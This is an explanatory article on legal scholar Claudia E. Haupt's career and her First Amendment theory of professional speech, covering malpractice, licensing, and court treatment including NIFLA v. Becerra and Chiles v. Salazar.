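# Claudia E. Haupt: career, theory of professional speech and work on AI advice

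## Who is Claudia Haupt, and what path took her to Northeastern?

Claudia E. Haupt is a legal scholar and political scientist at Northeastern University in Boston, where she is Professor of Law and Political Science and co-directs the law school's Center for Health Policy and Law. She first qualified as a lawyer in Germany, then took further law degrees in the United States, and she may practice in both Germany and New York, according to her Northeastern Law faculty page. She is known for her theory of professional speech, which is the advice that a doctor, lawyer or other professional gives a client within a professional relationship, drawing on the profession's knowledge. The theory offers an explanation of why a court may hold a doctor liable for telling a patient something false about a drug, when the First Amendment would generally protect a newspaper columnist who printed the same claim.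 This difference began to matter for AI once people started asking software for medical and legal advice, because a chatbot can produce the words of such advice without a professional's license, duties or liability. Haupt has written about AI advice since 2018, four years before ChatGPT appeared.

Her work assumes some knowledge of American law. The First Amendment to the US Constitution limits government regulation of speech and religion. It binds only government, so a private company may restrict speech that a state may not. States license doctors, lawyers and members of many other occupations, which lets them decide who may practice and discipline those who practice badly. Malpractice liability is a professional's legal responsibility for harm caused by falling below the profession's standard. Courts take that standard from the profession, asking what a reasonably well-qualified practitioner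 would have done. A fiduciary duty is a duty of loyalty and care owed to someone who must rely on another person's knowledge or power, as a patient relies on a doctor. But advice is speech, so when a licensing board disciplines a doctor for bad advice, or a court awards damages for it, the state is penalizing her for what she said, which the First Amendment ordinarily prevents.

### Cologne and Washington

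Haupt earned her first law degree at the University of Cologne in 2003. Her CV on Northeastern's website, current to August 2026, next lists a clerkship at the Regional Court of Appeals of Cologne from 2005 to 2007. This was very likely the practical training of about two years that German law graduates complete under the courts before they can join the bar, since she joined the German bar in 2007. She then practiced in the information technology and telecommunications section of the law firm Graf von Westphalen until 2008, when she also completed a PhD in political science at Cologne.

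By that time she was already publishing in American law journals. Her 2005 article, subtitled "Damned If You Do and Damned If You Don't", compared how Germany and the United States regulate hate speech. Germany's constitution, the Basic Law, protects free expression but allows laws to limit it, and the criminal code punishes incitement to hatred, while most hate speech is lawful in the United States. She published two more comparative articles, one in 2007 on ritual slaughter, where religious freedom conflicts with animal protection, and one in 2008 on neo-Nazi demonstrations in Germany.

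Another article drew on her legal practice. In *Information Technology Meets Healthcare*, Brisch and Haupt (2009) surveyed German and European plans for electronic health cards, electronic medical records and online health services. Klaus Brisch was a partner at Graf von Westphalen. They concentrated on data protection and electronic signatures, and then discussed DocMorris, an online pharmacy whose business in Germany led to a case before the European Court of Justice. The court had to decide whether a national ban on selling medicines over the internet was compatible with the free movement of goods within the EU, and the German legislature rewrote its own law before the ruling came. The article opens with a newspaper columnist's line that computers would collect and disseminate data "while letting doctors do the doctoring". That division of labor fairly describes digital health in 2009,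 but Haupt's later articles on AI concern software that also does some of the doctors' work.

She had meanwhile moved to Washington, where she earned an LLM, a one-year master's degree in law, with highest honors from George Washington University in 2009. She stayed at its law school until 2012 as a lecturer and as a fellow in international and comparative law. She taught comparative constitutional law and professional responsibility, the standard American course on the rules that govern lawyers' conduct. The professional responsibility course is the first item on her CV that concerns the professions as such.

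Haupt's main work from these years was *Religion-State Relations in the United States and Germany* (2012), a book that grew out of her Cologne thesis. Both countries' constitutions forbid an official church, the American one in the First Amendment's Establishment Clause and the German Basic Law in the sentence "there shall be no state church". Judges in both countries also say that the state must be neutral in matters of religion, and Haupt asked whether they mean the same thing by neutrality. She compared decisions on school prayer, religious symbols in classrooms, teachers' religious clothing and religious displays in courthouses, then traced the political and social history behind them.

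Haupt argued that American and German law on church and state are approaching each other from opposite ends. American law started from a strong idea of separation, and "neutrality" there has come to mean less distance between church and state, while in German law, which started from extensive cooperation, it has come to mean more. The shared word therefore doesn't show that the two countries' courts have adopted the same principle. Haupt thinks neutrality is probably incoherent as an abstract idea but still useful to liberal democracies.

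The German public lawyer Markus Thiel reviewed the book in 2013, and Haupt replied in the same post, *Book Review/Response*. Thiel, an "avowed skeptic" about comparative constitutional law, praised the final chapter but found the comparison lopsided. He counted three pages on the role of history in German constitutional interpretation against seventeen for the United States, and he wanted a proper treatment of the German constitutional articles and the academic debate about them. Haupt replied, convincingly, that the American pages deal largely with originalism, the view that the constitution keeps its original meaning, and that Germany has hardly any such debate. She more or less conceded his point about the scholarship. Academic writing carries more weight with German judges than with American ones, so a study built on judicial opinions will undervalue it. But she did not concede the point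 about doctrine, arguing that comparing formal rules was perhaps the least useful way to compare constitutions, since the rules can work quite differently in practice.

### Columbia and the turn to expert knowledge

Haupt went to Columbia Law School in 2012 as an Associate in Law, a three-year post in which she taught legal research and writing. From 2014 to 2016 she was also a postdoctoral researcher at Columbia's Institute for Religion, Culture and Public Life. In 2017 she received Columbia's JSD, a research doctorate in law. Kent Greenawalt, a leading scholar of free speech and religious freedom, advised her on the dissertation, *Expert Knowledge in First Amendment Theory and Doctrine*. It consists of three articles that she also published separately. The first is about religious symbols and the other two are about professional advice.

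The first article, "Active Symbols" (2014), starts from two school graduations. A member of the clergy offered a nonsectarian prayer at the first, and the Supreme Court held in 1992 that this violated the Establishment Clause. The second was a public school ceremony held without prayer in an evangelical church, beneath an enormous cross. A panel of federal appeals judges allowed it in 2011, but the full court reversed the panel the next year, over three dissents. Haupt attributed the judges' difficulty to their habit of treating religious images as "passive" and religious words as active. Judges had been relying on intuition to decide whether images affect people less than words do, which is a factual question. She turned to cognitive neuroscience and concluded that images are at least as active as text. She therefore argued that courts should weigh a religious message by its communicative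 impact, whatever its medium.

Haupt uses neuroscience only to explain how images communicate, and treats the meaning of a symbol as a matter of cultural interpretation. The speed or force with which the brain takes in a cross therefore does not settle what the cross means or whether it puts pressure on anyone. This makes her argument easier to defend but more limited, because the hard cases often depend on what a symbol means.

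In her dissertation's introduction, Haupt (2017) connects "Active Symbols" to her work on doctors and lawyers. Their common subject is expert knowledge, which fits poorly with First Amendment law because the law tends to treat speakers as equals and their claims as opinions. "Active Symbols" deals with courts that need knowledge they lack. "Professional Speech" (2016) argues that the First Amendment should prevent the government from distorting knowledge as it passes from professional to client. "Unprofessional Advice" (2017) addresses the limits of that protection. As in "Active Symbols," Haupt relies on an expert community, arguing that the profession's shared methods determine which advice counts as good and that bad advice remains open to malpractice claims.

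The three articles do not depend on one another, so judges could stop calling crosses passive and still reject everything Haupt says about doctors. From her work on religion to her work on the professions, she carried over the view that judges and legislators go wrong when they decide by instinct a question that experts have the methods to answer. The shift took place in 2014, when "Active Symbols" came out and, in August, she presented "Professional Speech" at Columbia. Federal appeals courts were then disagreeing over laws that restricted what doctors and therapists could say to patients.

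### Yale and Northeastern

From 2016 to 2018 Haupt worked on technology and health at Yale Law School. She was a resident fellow of the Information Society Project, a research center that the constitutional scholar Jack Balkin founded in 1997 to study how the internet and other information technologies affect law and society. Its fellows present unfinished work at workshops and conferences. Haupt coordinated the fellows' workshop, and she has remained an affiliated fellow since leaving. While she was there, Balkin was developing the idea of the information fiduciary, a company that owes duties of loyalty and care to the people whose data it holds, and Haupt later wrote about it.

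Her other post was a research fellowship at Yale's Solomon Center for Health Law and Policy. She co-taught a seminar on law and the opioid crisis and co-wrote two articles on the crisis in 2018, one about physicians' autonomy and the other about civil commitment, the court-ordered treatment of people who have not agreed to it. In 2017 and 2018 she also held a fellowship at Data & Society, a New York institute that studies the social effects of data and automation. Her Data & Society profile lists a June 2018 talk on how different countries balance protecting speech against regulating it. That same month, the institute published a short piece of hers on AI in the doctor-patient relationship, the earliest AI title on her CV.

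Northeastern hired Haupt in 2018 as an associate professor of law and political science and made her a full professor in 2023. Her law courses are constitutional law, a seminar on the religion clauses of the First Amendment, and torts, the law of civil wrongs, which includes malpractice.

Haupt has continued her comparative work, now mostly on online speech. In *Regulating Speech Online* (2022), she examined the Network Enforcement Act, or NetzDG, which the German parliament passed in 2017. It was meant to enforce, on social networks, the speech prohibitions already in German law. Networks had to set up a complaints procedure and remove obviously illegal posts within twenty-four hours, or risk fines. American critics tended to attack the prohibitions themselves, while German critics mostly accepted them but worried that private companies would decide what was illegal and delete lawful posts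 for fear of fines. Haupt took the German worries seriously, though she noted that the data so far did not show such overblocking.

Her main complaint was that American scholars take their own rule as the baseline, although it is an outlier among democracies, and defend free speech almost entirely through the "marketplace of ideas", the theory that good ideas prevail in open competition. She would start from democratic self-government, a justification with deep American roots that Germans can also accept. She did not propose that the United States copy NetzDG. To the objection that authoritarian governments will copy it, she replied that the danger comes from the lack of a constitutional democracy around the law. This is a good defense of Germany's right to have such a statute, but it does less to address the fear that a democratic precedent gives other governments an excuse, since the German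 constitution can't stop them from citing it.

The article also shows how her comparative work connects with her work on the professions. Haupt doubts that content neutrality, the rule that government ordinarily may not regulate speech because of its content, makes sense for every kind of speech. A strict version of the rule would make malpractice law impossible, because a court has to consider the content of advice to find it negligent.

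Haupt has written about health and the First Amendment from the government's side with Wendy Parmet, a Northeastern colleague who works on public health law. "Public Health Originalism and the First Amendment" came out in 2021, and "Lethal Lies", on government speech and distorted science, in 2022. A shorter piece in 2023 discussed the professional standards that should apply to clinicians who hold public office. The pandemic had made the subject somewhat more urgent. When the health law center made Haupt its faculty fellow for 2020–21, she planned to study how the First Amendment should treat experts who advise the public at large. As she explained in Northeastern Law's *Haupt Named Health Faculty Fellow* (2021), the law does not prohibit bad advice outside the professional relationship. A doctor can therefore say things on television that would expose her to a malpractice suit if she said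 them to a patient. Haupt has since joined Parmet as the center's faculty co-director.

She returned to Yale as a visiting professor in the fall of 2023 and again in the spring of 2026, both times to teach public health law. In 2025, she spent two terms at Oxford's Institute of European and Comparative Law, studying why American and European discussions of online speech regulation so often fail. Northeastern Law's *Oxford Interlude* reports that she also lectured on medical AI in the spring of 2025 and will use the material in her second book, *Professional Speech*, forthcoming from Cambridge University Press.

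## What is her theory of professional speech?

No American court has found that malpractice liability violates the First Amendment. Yet doctors also rely on the First Amendment when a legislature tells them what to say. South Dakota, for example, required doctors to warn women seeking abortions about an increased risk of suicide, a claim Haupt regarded as contrary to medical knowledge. In her 2016 article, she looked for a principle that would let the state punish bad advice but prevent it from requiring warnings like this one.

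In *Professional Speech*, Haupt starts from the fact that people consult doctors and lawyers because they lack knowledge they need for important decisions. For the same reason, they usually can't tell whether the advice is any good. The professional learned what she knows from a profession that keeps testing and revising its knowledge, and her client relies on this shared knowledge more than on her personal opinions. Her advice is therefore valuable only if it accurately conveys what the profession knows. Haupt concludes that the First Amendment should allow malpractice judgments against careless doctors, since these protect the value of advice, but forbid statutes that destroy it by making careful doctors tell patients something the profession rejects.

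Haupt calls a profession a knowledge community, a network of people who share knowledge and experience through training and practice. Its members need not agree on everything, but they agree on what counts as a good reason, and this limits the opinions they can defend to one another. Haupt adapted the idea from research in management and the social sciences, and uses it to help decide whose advice her theory covers. A federal appeals court had treated the predictions of a fortune teller known as Psychic Sophie as professional speech because she advised clients on their individual circumstances. Haupt objected that fortune tellers do not belong to a knowledge community. She also excludes the clergy, historically one of the learned professions, because competing claims to ultimate truth are incompatible with shared standards of validity.

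Advice counts as professional speech only if a professional gives it to her client and it conveys a knowledge community's insights. A doctor's diet book does not qualify, because she has no professional relationship with its readers. Nor does a doctor's advice to vote for Obama, even if she gives it to a patient during an appointment, because it isn't medical advice. In both cases she has the same free speech rights as any other citizen.

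### Why the First Amendment should protect advice

Scholars usually defend free speech by appealing to personal autonomy, the marketplace of ideas or democratic self-government. Haupt declined to rank these justifications and argued that all of them support protecting professional advice, though in an unusual form.

Her autonomy argument covers both the client and the professional. The client has an interest in making her own decision, which she can't do if someone has corrupted the information. The professional has an interest in speaking according to her profession's standards. This differs from the usual freedom to say what one thinks, because a patient expects her doctor not to dispute the profession's conclusions while advising her. Haupt also used autonomy to argue against the popular comparison of professional speech to commercial speech, such as advertising. Advertisers pay for their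 own speech, but a client pays for the advice she receives, which may concern her own body or liberty.

The marketplace of ideas describes a medical appointment poorly, because a patient cannot test her doctor's opinion against its rivals, and malpractice law punishes the doctor for ideas that a free market would tolerate. Haupt instead placed the competition within the profession, where researchers test claims through peer review and attempts at falsification before doctors use them to advise patients. She called this an "epistemic marketplace", in which laypeople do not take part. In her theory, the state should not interfere with that process, and the doctor should be free to pass on its results.

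Haupt's self-government argument is that professionals supply specialized knowledge citizens could not otherwise obtain, so advice given to many individuals gradually improves public opinion. She acknowledged that patients are probably thinking about their illness, not health policy. This is her weakest argument, because the possibility of later political action would justify protecting almost any useful information, including a mechanic's opinion of a car. Her theory depends mostly on the autonomy argument, which explains why a patient needs both a doctor who is free to tell her the truth and a court that will hold the doctor responsible for doing so.

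### How the same standard limits advice

Haupt wants the First Amendment to strongly protect advice that meets the profession's standard. Advice that falls below the standard would get no constitutional protection, and only that advice could lead to liability. In an ordinary malpractice case, the jury settles the facts. Under Haupt's approach, a judge would decide whether the advice met the standard, and an appeals court would review the facts independently. This would give doctors who followed the standard a safeguard against a hostile jury.

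She applied the same test to legislation. Under it, a state may adopt the profession's own view. California and New Jersey did so when they relied on professional associations' statements to ban conversion therapy for minors, which is intended to change a patient's sexual orientation. The Supreme Court considered a law of this kind in Chiles v. Salazar in 2026. Haupt thought the therapy was speech, but that the state could restrict it because the profession had rejected it. She still had doubts about writing professional knowledge into statutes, since the knowledge may change before the legislature updates the law.

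Under Haupt's theory, a state may not contradict a profession by requiring its members to make false statements or forbidding them to make accurate ones. She extended this principle to decisions about which information is relevant. Some states made doctors show or describe an ultrasound to women seeking abortions. The information was true, but she argued that doctors should decide whether a patient needs it. The government can still express its own view under its own name, but it can't use the doctor's authority to do so.

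"Unprofessional Advice" (2017) deals with professionals who depart from the mainstream. Haupt argued that the First Amendment should protect a range of advice, including minority opinions, so long as the professional reached it by the profession's shared methods. Her example was a federal court decision that protected doctors who recommended marijuana to patients while scientists were still debating its benefits. A pharmacist who refuses on religious grounds to tell customers about certain contraceptives relies on a belief from outside the profession's way of reasoning. Haupt would not protect his advice as professional speech, even against a malpractice claim. In a review for Jotwell, an online journal of legal scholarship, the law professor Carl Coleman called the approach in Haupt's two articles "coherent and convincing".

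These distinctions all require courts to look at what the professional said, which conflicts with content neutrality. Haupt's *Professional Speech and the Content-Neutrality Trap* (2017) responded to Wollschlaeger, a decision that relied on content neutrality to strike down most of a Florida law restricting doctors' questions about guns. She agreed that the restriction on routine questions was unconstitutional but thought the court's reasoning would endanger malpractice law. Content neutrality exists to stop officials from suppressing ideas they dislike, but a malpractice court has to prefer some ideas to others. Haupt would have courts ask whether a regulation agrees with professional knowledge. Her argument against content neutrality is strong, but her test requires judges to know some medicine or trust someone who does, whereas they can recognize a content-based law without knowing any.

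Licensing raises a similar problem because it looks like a prior restraint, a ban on speaking without permission. Courts are especially suspicious of such bans, and opponents of licensing had begun to challenge it on First Amendment grounds. In 2014 one federal appeals court struck down a licensing requirement for tour guides in Washington, while another upheld one in New Orleans. In her 2016 article Haupt had said only that licensing rules do not usually touch the content of advice. In *Licensing Knowledge*, Haupt (2019) went further and argued that licensing and speech protection serve the same interests, since both help the client get reliable advice. Licensing checks that the adviser is competent, and speech protection keeps the state from distorting what a competent adviser says.

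Haupt therefore concludes that the First Amendment neither requires nor forbids licensing. States may license professionals under their general power to protect health and safety, and courts should apply their most lenient test, upholding a rule if it has a rational basis. She recognized that licensing can also keep out competitors and raise prices. Her defense is strongest for licenses that test the knowledge behind risky advice, and much weaker for tour guide licenses. Haupt seems to agree. In Northeastern Global News' *Who gets to give dietary advice?*, a story about a health coach's challenge to a licensing law, she said such laws were easiest to defend in fields where people could get hurt.

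### One false statement, three speakers

Suppose someone says that ivermectin, a deworming drug, cures COVID-19 and that people who take it can stay away from the hospital. Haupt's theory treats this statement differently depending on who makes it and to whom.

If a doctor gives her patient bad advice about a drug, and the patient follows it and becomes seriously ill, he can sue her for malpractice. The First Amendment gives her no defense, even if she sincerely believed in the drug. The licensing board can also discipline her. Haupt's theory and existing law agree on this case.

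If the same doctor says it on television, existing law treats her claim as an opinion in public debate. Viewers who fall ill can't sue her for malpractice. In 1997, a Colorado appeals court rejected such a claim over advice a dentist gave on television. Different rules would apply if she were selling the drug, since the government may regulate misleading commercial speech. In a 2022 blog post, Haupt called this difference in how the law treats advice to one patient and advice to millions of viewers "the Dr. Oz paradox", after the television doctor Mehmet Oz.

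Haupt (2023), in *Pseudoprofessional Advice*, argued that the law should treat a doctor who gives advice on television differently from other speakers in public debate. She defined pseudoprofessional advice as advice that a licensed professional gives outside a professional relationship and that contradicts the profession's knowledge. The law treats speakers in public debate as equals because citizens who govern themselves must judge ideas for themselves. But a doctor still has her expertise when she speaks on television, and viewers have reason to trust her because the state has licensed her. Haupt thought that letting injured viewers sue would restrict speech too much, and that leaving others to correct the doctor would do too little about the harm. She preferred to have the licensing authorities discipline the doctor, but only to keep her advice tied to professional knowledge in order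 to prevent harm.

The First Amendment protects health claims that an athlete or podcaster without a medical license makes to the public, and Haupt would keep that rule. She noted that people follow the football player Tom Brady's diet because of his career, and that he has no license that would lead them to think he is a medical expert. Someone without a license who gives such advice to an individual, as a doctor would, may instead be practicing medicine illegally.

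The television case is the most contestable part of the theory. In 2016 Haupt had described professionals who address the public as ordinary citizens, free to dispute their profession's consensus. Her 2023 proposal would remove some of that freedom, and a board that can end a doctor's career has considerable power over what she says on the air. Coleman, who had praised the earlier work, argued in 2022 that disciplining doctors for speech outside the professional relationship is unconstitutional without evidence of "actual malice", meaning that the doctor knew the claim was false or recklessly ignored the possibility. That rule would protect a doctor who sincerely believes in ivermectin. Haupt's definition does not depend on what the doctor believed, so it is better at preventing harm but more dangerous to honest dissenters. Much therefore depends on whether a board can distinguish advising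 viewers from arguing about the science, when the same sentence on television may do both.

Joseph Blocher, a law professor at Duke, accepted most of the proposal and went further, arguing in *Autonomy and Disciplinarity* (2023) that the state need not show harm. Someone who practices law without a license can't escape liability by proving that the advice was sound, so he thinks a doctor who departs from professional standards on television should not escape it just because nobody followed the advice. The analogy is weaker than it looks because rules against unlicensed practice control who may take on clients, and the television doctor has taken on none. Haupt also relies heavily on harm to justify restricting speech that would otherwise be fully protected. Without it, her proposal would cover a lot of eccentric but harmless speech.

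Blocher also asked who decides which rules apply. A doctor can't turn professional speech into public debate just by announcing that she is speaking as a private citizen, because the category depends on social roles that she does not control. She can still influence which rules apply by leaving the profession, attaching a disclaimer, or appearing on television instead of seeing a patient. Blocher treated all three as forms of "exit", a term he took from the economist Albert Hirschman. She can also use her "voice" to try to change the profession from inside. Blocher suggested that professionals will take their disagreements to the public more often when the profession ignores internal critics, or when membership is no longer worth much. This is a useful addition to the work of Haupt, who explains how professional knowledge should reach clients but says less about why some professionals stop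 accepting it.

### Does advice need its own rule?

Some scholars reject professional speech as a separate category, as the constitutional scholar Rodney Smolla did in a 2016 article in the West Virginia Law Review. The Supreme Court also declined to recognize the category in NIFLA v. Becerra (2018). Without it, a court starts from the same rules for a doctor's advice as for other speech. This position is attractive because, if licensed speakers had fewer rights, a legislature could reduce anyone's free speech rights by creating a license requirement.

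Haupt has a good reply to the worry about licenses. Her category depends on a knowledge community, which a legislature can't create by passing a licensing law, and she wants strong protection against the state for speech within that category. She also points out that the law already treats advice differently, and that even the NIFLA majority accepted malpractice liability and informed consent, the rule that doctors must tell patients what they need to know before agreeing to treatment. Ordinary free speech rules would forbid imposing such duties on a newspaper columnist. A critic like Smolla can accept these duties as old exceptions without building a theory on them, but he then has to explain in some other way why they are acceptable and the South Dakota warning is not.

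Haupt's reply is less complete for borderline occupations, because she offers no theory of how an occupation becomes a profession and concentrates on clear cases such as medicine and law. A judge in a case about a health coach or an interior designer would have to decide whether a knowledge community exists, and would have only general guidance from her definition.

### When professions are divided or wrong

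Haupt's theory relies heavily on professional knowledge, so it has to deal with professions that disagree or make mistakes. She handles disagreement by borrowing from malpractice law, which protects a doctor who follows a respectable minority of her colleagues. She separates claims that the profession has not yet settled from claims that it has tested and rejected, and would protect only the unsettled ones. This works well for medical marijuana, but less well when people dispute whether the profession has reached a conclusion, as some did over the harms of talk-only conversion therapy. Haupt answered that judges and legislators are poorly placed to evaluate the research and should defer to the profession, and she cited the American Psychological Association's position. In practice, this lets a large association speak for the knowledge community, although she had said that professional knowledge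 also forms outside such associations.

Professions' mistakes are harder for her theory to deal with. Haupt acknowledges that the American Medical Association led the nineteenth-century campaign to criminalize abortion and that homosexuality remained on the official list of mental disorders until 1973. She answers that professions correct themselves by their own standards and need freedom from the state to do so. She also limits deference to matters on which professions have special knowledge. Medical training does not make anyone better at value judgments, and courts need not trust a profession's views on whether its members should advertise.

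These limits would have helped in some of the old cases, since much of the argument about abortion and homosexuality concerned morality. But professionals presented their moral views as medical knowledge, and an outsider could not easily have separated the two. Her theory would have protected a therapist who told a gay patient in 1965 that he was not ill, if the therapist had reasoned by the profession's methods. It would also have counted against a law forbidding doctors to call the patient sick, because the law would have contradicted the profession. Haupt's source for the change in 1973 attributes it partly to "broader social norms", which suggests that the profession did not correct itself entirely from within.

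This does not defeat the theory, because legislatures also make mistakes about medicine and have less expertise to discover them. But it means Haupt is asking patients to accept the profession's errors in exchange for protection from the state's. That is probably a good exchange for questions about drug doses, but a more doubtful one where a profession has an interest in the answer or shares the prejudices of its time.

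Haupt is developing the theory at length in her forthcoming book, *Professional Speech: Knowledge Communities and the Regulation of Expertise*. She presented the project at Yale and Harvard in November 2025. Her CV listed no publication date for the book as of August (Haupt, 2026).

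## How have courts treated the theory?

Before 2018, federal appeals courts often reached the results Haupt wanted, but seldom for her reasons. Some treated professional speech as a separate category, mainly to give it less protection. In Pickup v. Brown, the Ninth Circuit, which covers the western states, upheld California's ban on conversion therapy for minors. Middle Tennessee State University's *Professional Speech Doctrine* explains that the judges thought doctors' free speech rights were strongest when they discussed public issues and weaker when they treated patients. Haupt agreed with the result but disagreed with the approach because she thinks good advice to a patient deserves strong protection.

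Wollschlaeger v. Governor of Florida showed how unsettled the category of professional speech was. A Florida pediatrician had told a mother to find another doctor after she refused to say whether she kept guns at home. In 2011 the legislature restricted doctors from asking patients about guns, recording the answers, harassing gun owners or discriminating against them. Doctors sued. A panel of three appeals judges upheld the law three times in 2014 and 2015, on different legal grounds each time. One of its opinions treated the doctors' questions as professional speech with reduced protection.

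In 2017 the full Eleventh Circuit struck down all of the law restricting doctors' questions about guns except its rule against discrimination. The judges found that the legislature had relied on six anecdotes, and they held that the speakers' membership in a profession did not justify applying the most lenient test. The doctors would also have won under Haupt's theory, since their profession regards questions about guns as a way to prevent injuries. But the court relied on content neutrality, the reasoning Haupt had criticized, rather than on professional knowledge.

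### NIFLA and the missing category

The Supreme Court considered professional speech in NIFLA v. Becerra (2018), a poor case for testing the idea. A California law regulated crisis pregnancy centers, which counsel women against abortion and often look like ordinary clinics. It required licensed centers to post a notice about publicly funded family planning, including abortion, and unlicensed centers to disclose that they had no license. The Ninth Circuit upheld the requirement for licensed centers as a regulation of professional speech.

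The Supreme Court sided with the centers by five votes to four. Justice Clarence Thomas wrote that the Court's precedents did not recognize professional speech as a separate category. He gave states more freedom in only two situations: when they require factual and uncontroversial disclosures about a service, and when they regulate professional conduct in a way that incidentally affects speech. He left open the possibility that someone might give a persuasive reason for a special category.

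Haupt (2018), in *The Limits of Professional Speech*, agreed with Thomas that the notices were not professional speech. They dealt with public funding and licensing, not medical knowledge, and a woman who read the notice and left would never have become a client. Haupt would still have upheld the notices as consumer protection, under the lenient test the Court applies to disclosures in advertising.

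She called the rest of the majority's reasoning incoherent, because Thomas rejected the category but still accepted malpractice liability and informed consent. The Court can explain informed consent fairly easily, because the doctor's warning usually accompanies a procedure, which states may regulate. Malpractice is harder to explain, and Haupt was right that the majority didn't explain it. A lawyer who gives ruinous advice about a contract has only spoken, but her client can still sue her.

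Two days after the NIFLA decision, lawyers for a Florida health coach told a federal court that the justices had "definitively rejected" the professional speech doctrine. The coach lost because the Eleventh Circuit decided in 2022 that Florida's licensing of dietitians regulated conduct and affected speech only incidentally.

The Second Circuit upheld another licensing law in Brokamp v. James (2023). Elizabeth Brokamp, a counselor licensed in Virginia, wanted to treat people in New York by video without obtaining a New York license. The court reasoned that the rule was content neutral because New York required a license to treat mental disorders regardless of what the counselor said. The rule therefore had to pass only intermediate scrutiny, which requires a rule to serve an important interest without restricting much more speech than necessary. Northeastern Law announced the next month that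 the Second Circuit had cited Haupt's scholarship, apparently referring to "Licensing Knowledge" and this case. The court agreed with her that the First Amendment permits such licenses, but it relied on content neutrality and applied a stricter test than she proposed.

### Chiles v. Salazar

NIFLA left appeals courts divided over bans on conversion therapy. The Eleventh Circuit blocked two local bans in Florida in 2020, and the Ninth Circuit upheld Washington State's ban in 2022. The Supreme Court resolved the disagreement in a case from Colorado.

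Kaley Chiles is a licensed counselor who treats her clients only by talking with them. Some want to reduce same-sex attraction or feel more at ease with their bodies. A 2019 Colorado law forbids licensed counselors to try to change a minor's sexual orientation or gender identity, but allows them to support a minor's exploration of identity or assist with a gender transition. Chiles asked the federal courts to stop Colorado from enforcing the law against her. A divided panel of the Tenth Circuit refused, reasoning that the law regulated treatment and needed only a rational basis.

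On March 31, 2026, the Supreme Court reversed by eight votes to one. Justice Neil Gorsuch called the question narrow, according to Howe's *Supreme Court sides with therapist in challenge to Colorado’s ban* (2026). The Court held that the law, as applied to Chiles's talk therapy, regulates speech based on viewpoint, and that the lower courts should have applied strict scrutiny. It sent the case back for them to apply that test, which requires Colorado to prove that its restriction is narrowly tailored to a compelling interest. The justices did not explicitly strike down the statute, according to Bloomberg Government's *Supreme Court Rules Against LGBTQ ‘Conversion Therapy’ Ban*, though Gorsuch strongly hinted that Colorado would lose.

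Gorsuch relied on the rule against viewpoint discrimination, which is regulation that favors one opinion over another. Colorado let a counselor help a teenager change gender but forbade her to help the same teenager avoid doing so. The state answered that therapy is treatment, which it may regulate even when the treatment involves words. Gorsuch replied that Chiles offers only words, so the law regulates "speech as speech". This is a strong point, because otherwise a state could avoid the First Amendment by calling a conversation a treatment. Haupt also regards talk therapy as speech, so she can't rely on Colorado's answer.

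Gorsuch's other main argument was that medical consensus changes over time. He cited Buck v. Bell, the 1927 decision that let Virginia sterilize people it considered unfit, as a warning about laws based on the expert opinion of their day. This is the majority's best argument against Haupt's theory, since a law that enforces the current consensus also silences the practitioner who later turns out to be right. Haupt has similar doubts about statutes but would still let a state enforce the profession's view, while Gorsuch would not let it do so in this way.

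Justice Elena Kagan joined the majority and wrote a short concurrence, which Justice Sonia Sotomayor joined. Kagan wrote that a law forbidding therapists to affirm a minor's sexual orientation or gender identity would raise the same First Amendment problem as Colorado's. Haupt would treat the two laws differently, because the profession supports affirming therapy and rejects conversion therapy.

Kagan also wrote that a law that restricts content without favoring a viewpoint would raise a "more difficult question". This helps Haupt less than it seems to, because laws that enforce professional knowledge usually have to favor one viewpoint. Colorado could write a neutral law by forbidding counselors to discuss sexual orientation with minors at all, but that would stop good advice along with the bad.

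### Jackson's dissent

Justice Ketanji Brown Jackson, dissenting alone, first argued, much as the Tenth Circuit had, that Colorado was regulating medical care and restricted speech only incidentally. She then drew on scholarship on professional speech to explain why the First Amendment should allow such regulation. In the passages reprinted in The Volokh Conspiracy's *Justice Jackson's Dissent* (2026), she defined "professional medical speech" as what a medical professional says to a client within their relationship, on matters within the professional's expertise, to provide care. Under this definition, the medical community determines what counts as expertise. Jackson's definition is close to Haupt's but limited to medicine.

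Much of Jackson's reasoning is also close to Haupt's. Jackson placed the marketplace of ideas within the profession, where doctors publish research and argue about the standard of care, and said patients can't be expected to evaluate those debates. On this reasoning, doctors are free to choose what they tell patients only if the advice meets that standard. Jackson added that every standard of care favors some viewpoints. For example, a state may stop a dietician from telling an anorexic patient to eat less while allowing advice to eat more.

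Jackson nevertheless gave professional speech less protection than Haupt would. Under Jackson's approach, a court would uphold a reasonable regulation of treatment unless the state was trying to suppress ideas, and it would treat a law's substantial departure from medical consensus as evidence of such an attempt. For Haupt, a law that makes doctors contradict their profession's knowledge violates the First Amendment whatever the legislature intended. The two tests would often produce the same result, but Haupt's would better protect doctors from a legislature that was sincerely mistaken about medicine.

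Jackson answered Gorsuch's point about changing consensus by noting that legislatures can amend their laws when the standard of care changes. But that does little to help a counselor whom the state disciplines before they do. Kagan objected that Jackson's argument conflated restrictions on content with restrictions on viewpoint, according to Bloomberg Government's *Liberal Bloc Splits in Supreme Court’s Conversion Therapy Ruling*.

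Jackson cited Haupt's 2016 article five times, by Northeastern Law's count. In Northeastern Law's *Haupt Heavily Cited by Justice Jackson in Supreme Court Conversion Therapy Case* (2026), Haupt endorsed Jackson's view that the First Amendment applies differently in different contexts. Jackson also relied on a 1999 article by Daniel Halberstam of the University of Michigan, who argued that states may regulate professional speech to support the professional's proper role but not to undermine it. Halberstam told Michigan Law that this model now has a "foothold" in the Court's published opinions but does not automatically lead to Jackson's conclusion about Colorado. Even a Court that accepted professional speech as a category might therefore have ruled for Chiles.

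Jackson's dissent is not binding. Lower courts must follow the majority in Chiles, which repeated that professional speech is not a separate category with less protection. Jackson's citations bring Haupt's argument to the attention of future judges, who could adopt it only where doing so is consistent with Chiles.

### Is malpractice law in danger?

Two weeks after the decision, Haupt and Robert Post, a free speech scholar at Yale, attacked it in *Marketplace of Malpractice* (2026), published on Verfassungsblog. They argued that because lawyers do nothing but talk, the majority's reasoning would make every rule about competent legal advice a regulation of "speech as speech". They imagined Gorsuch asking a lawyer to draft his will. If the will was invalid and he sued, the lawyer could not invoke the marketplace of ideas as a defense, because he had wanted a valid will, not a debate. Haupt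 and Post feared that the decision had put this protection for clients in doubt.

They also blamed the mistake on the Court's hostility to protections for LGBTQ people. This is a poor explanation for the votes of Kagan and Sotomayor. Their statement that the Court "struck down" Colorado's ban overstates the ruling, which left the lower courts to apply strict scrutiny.

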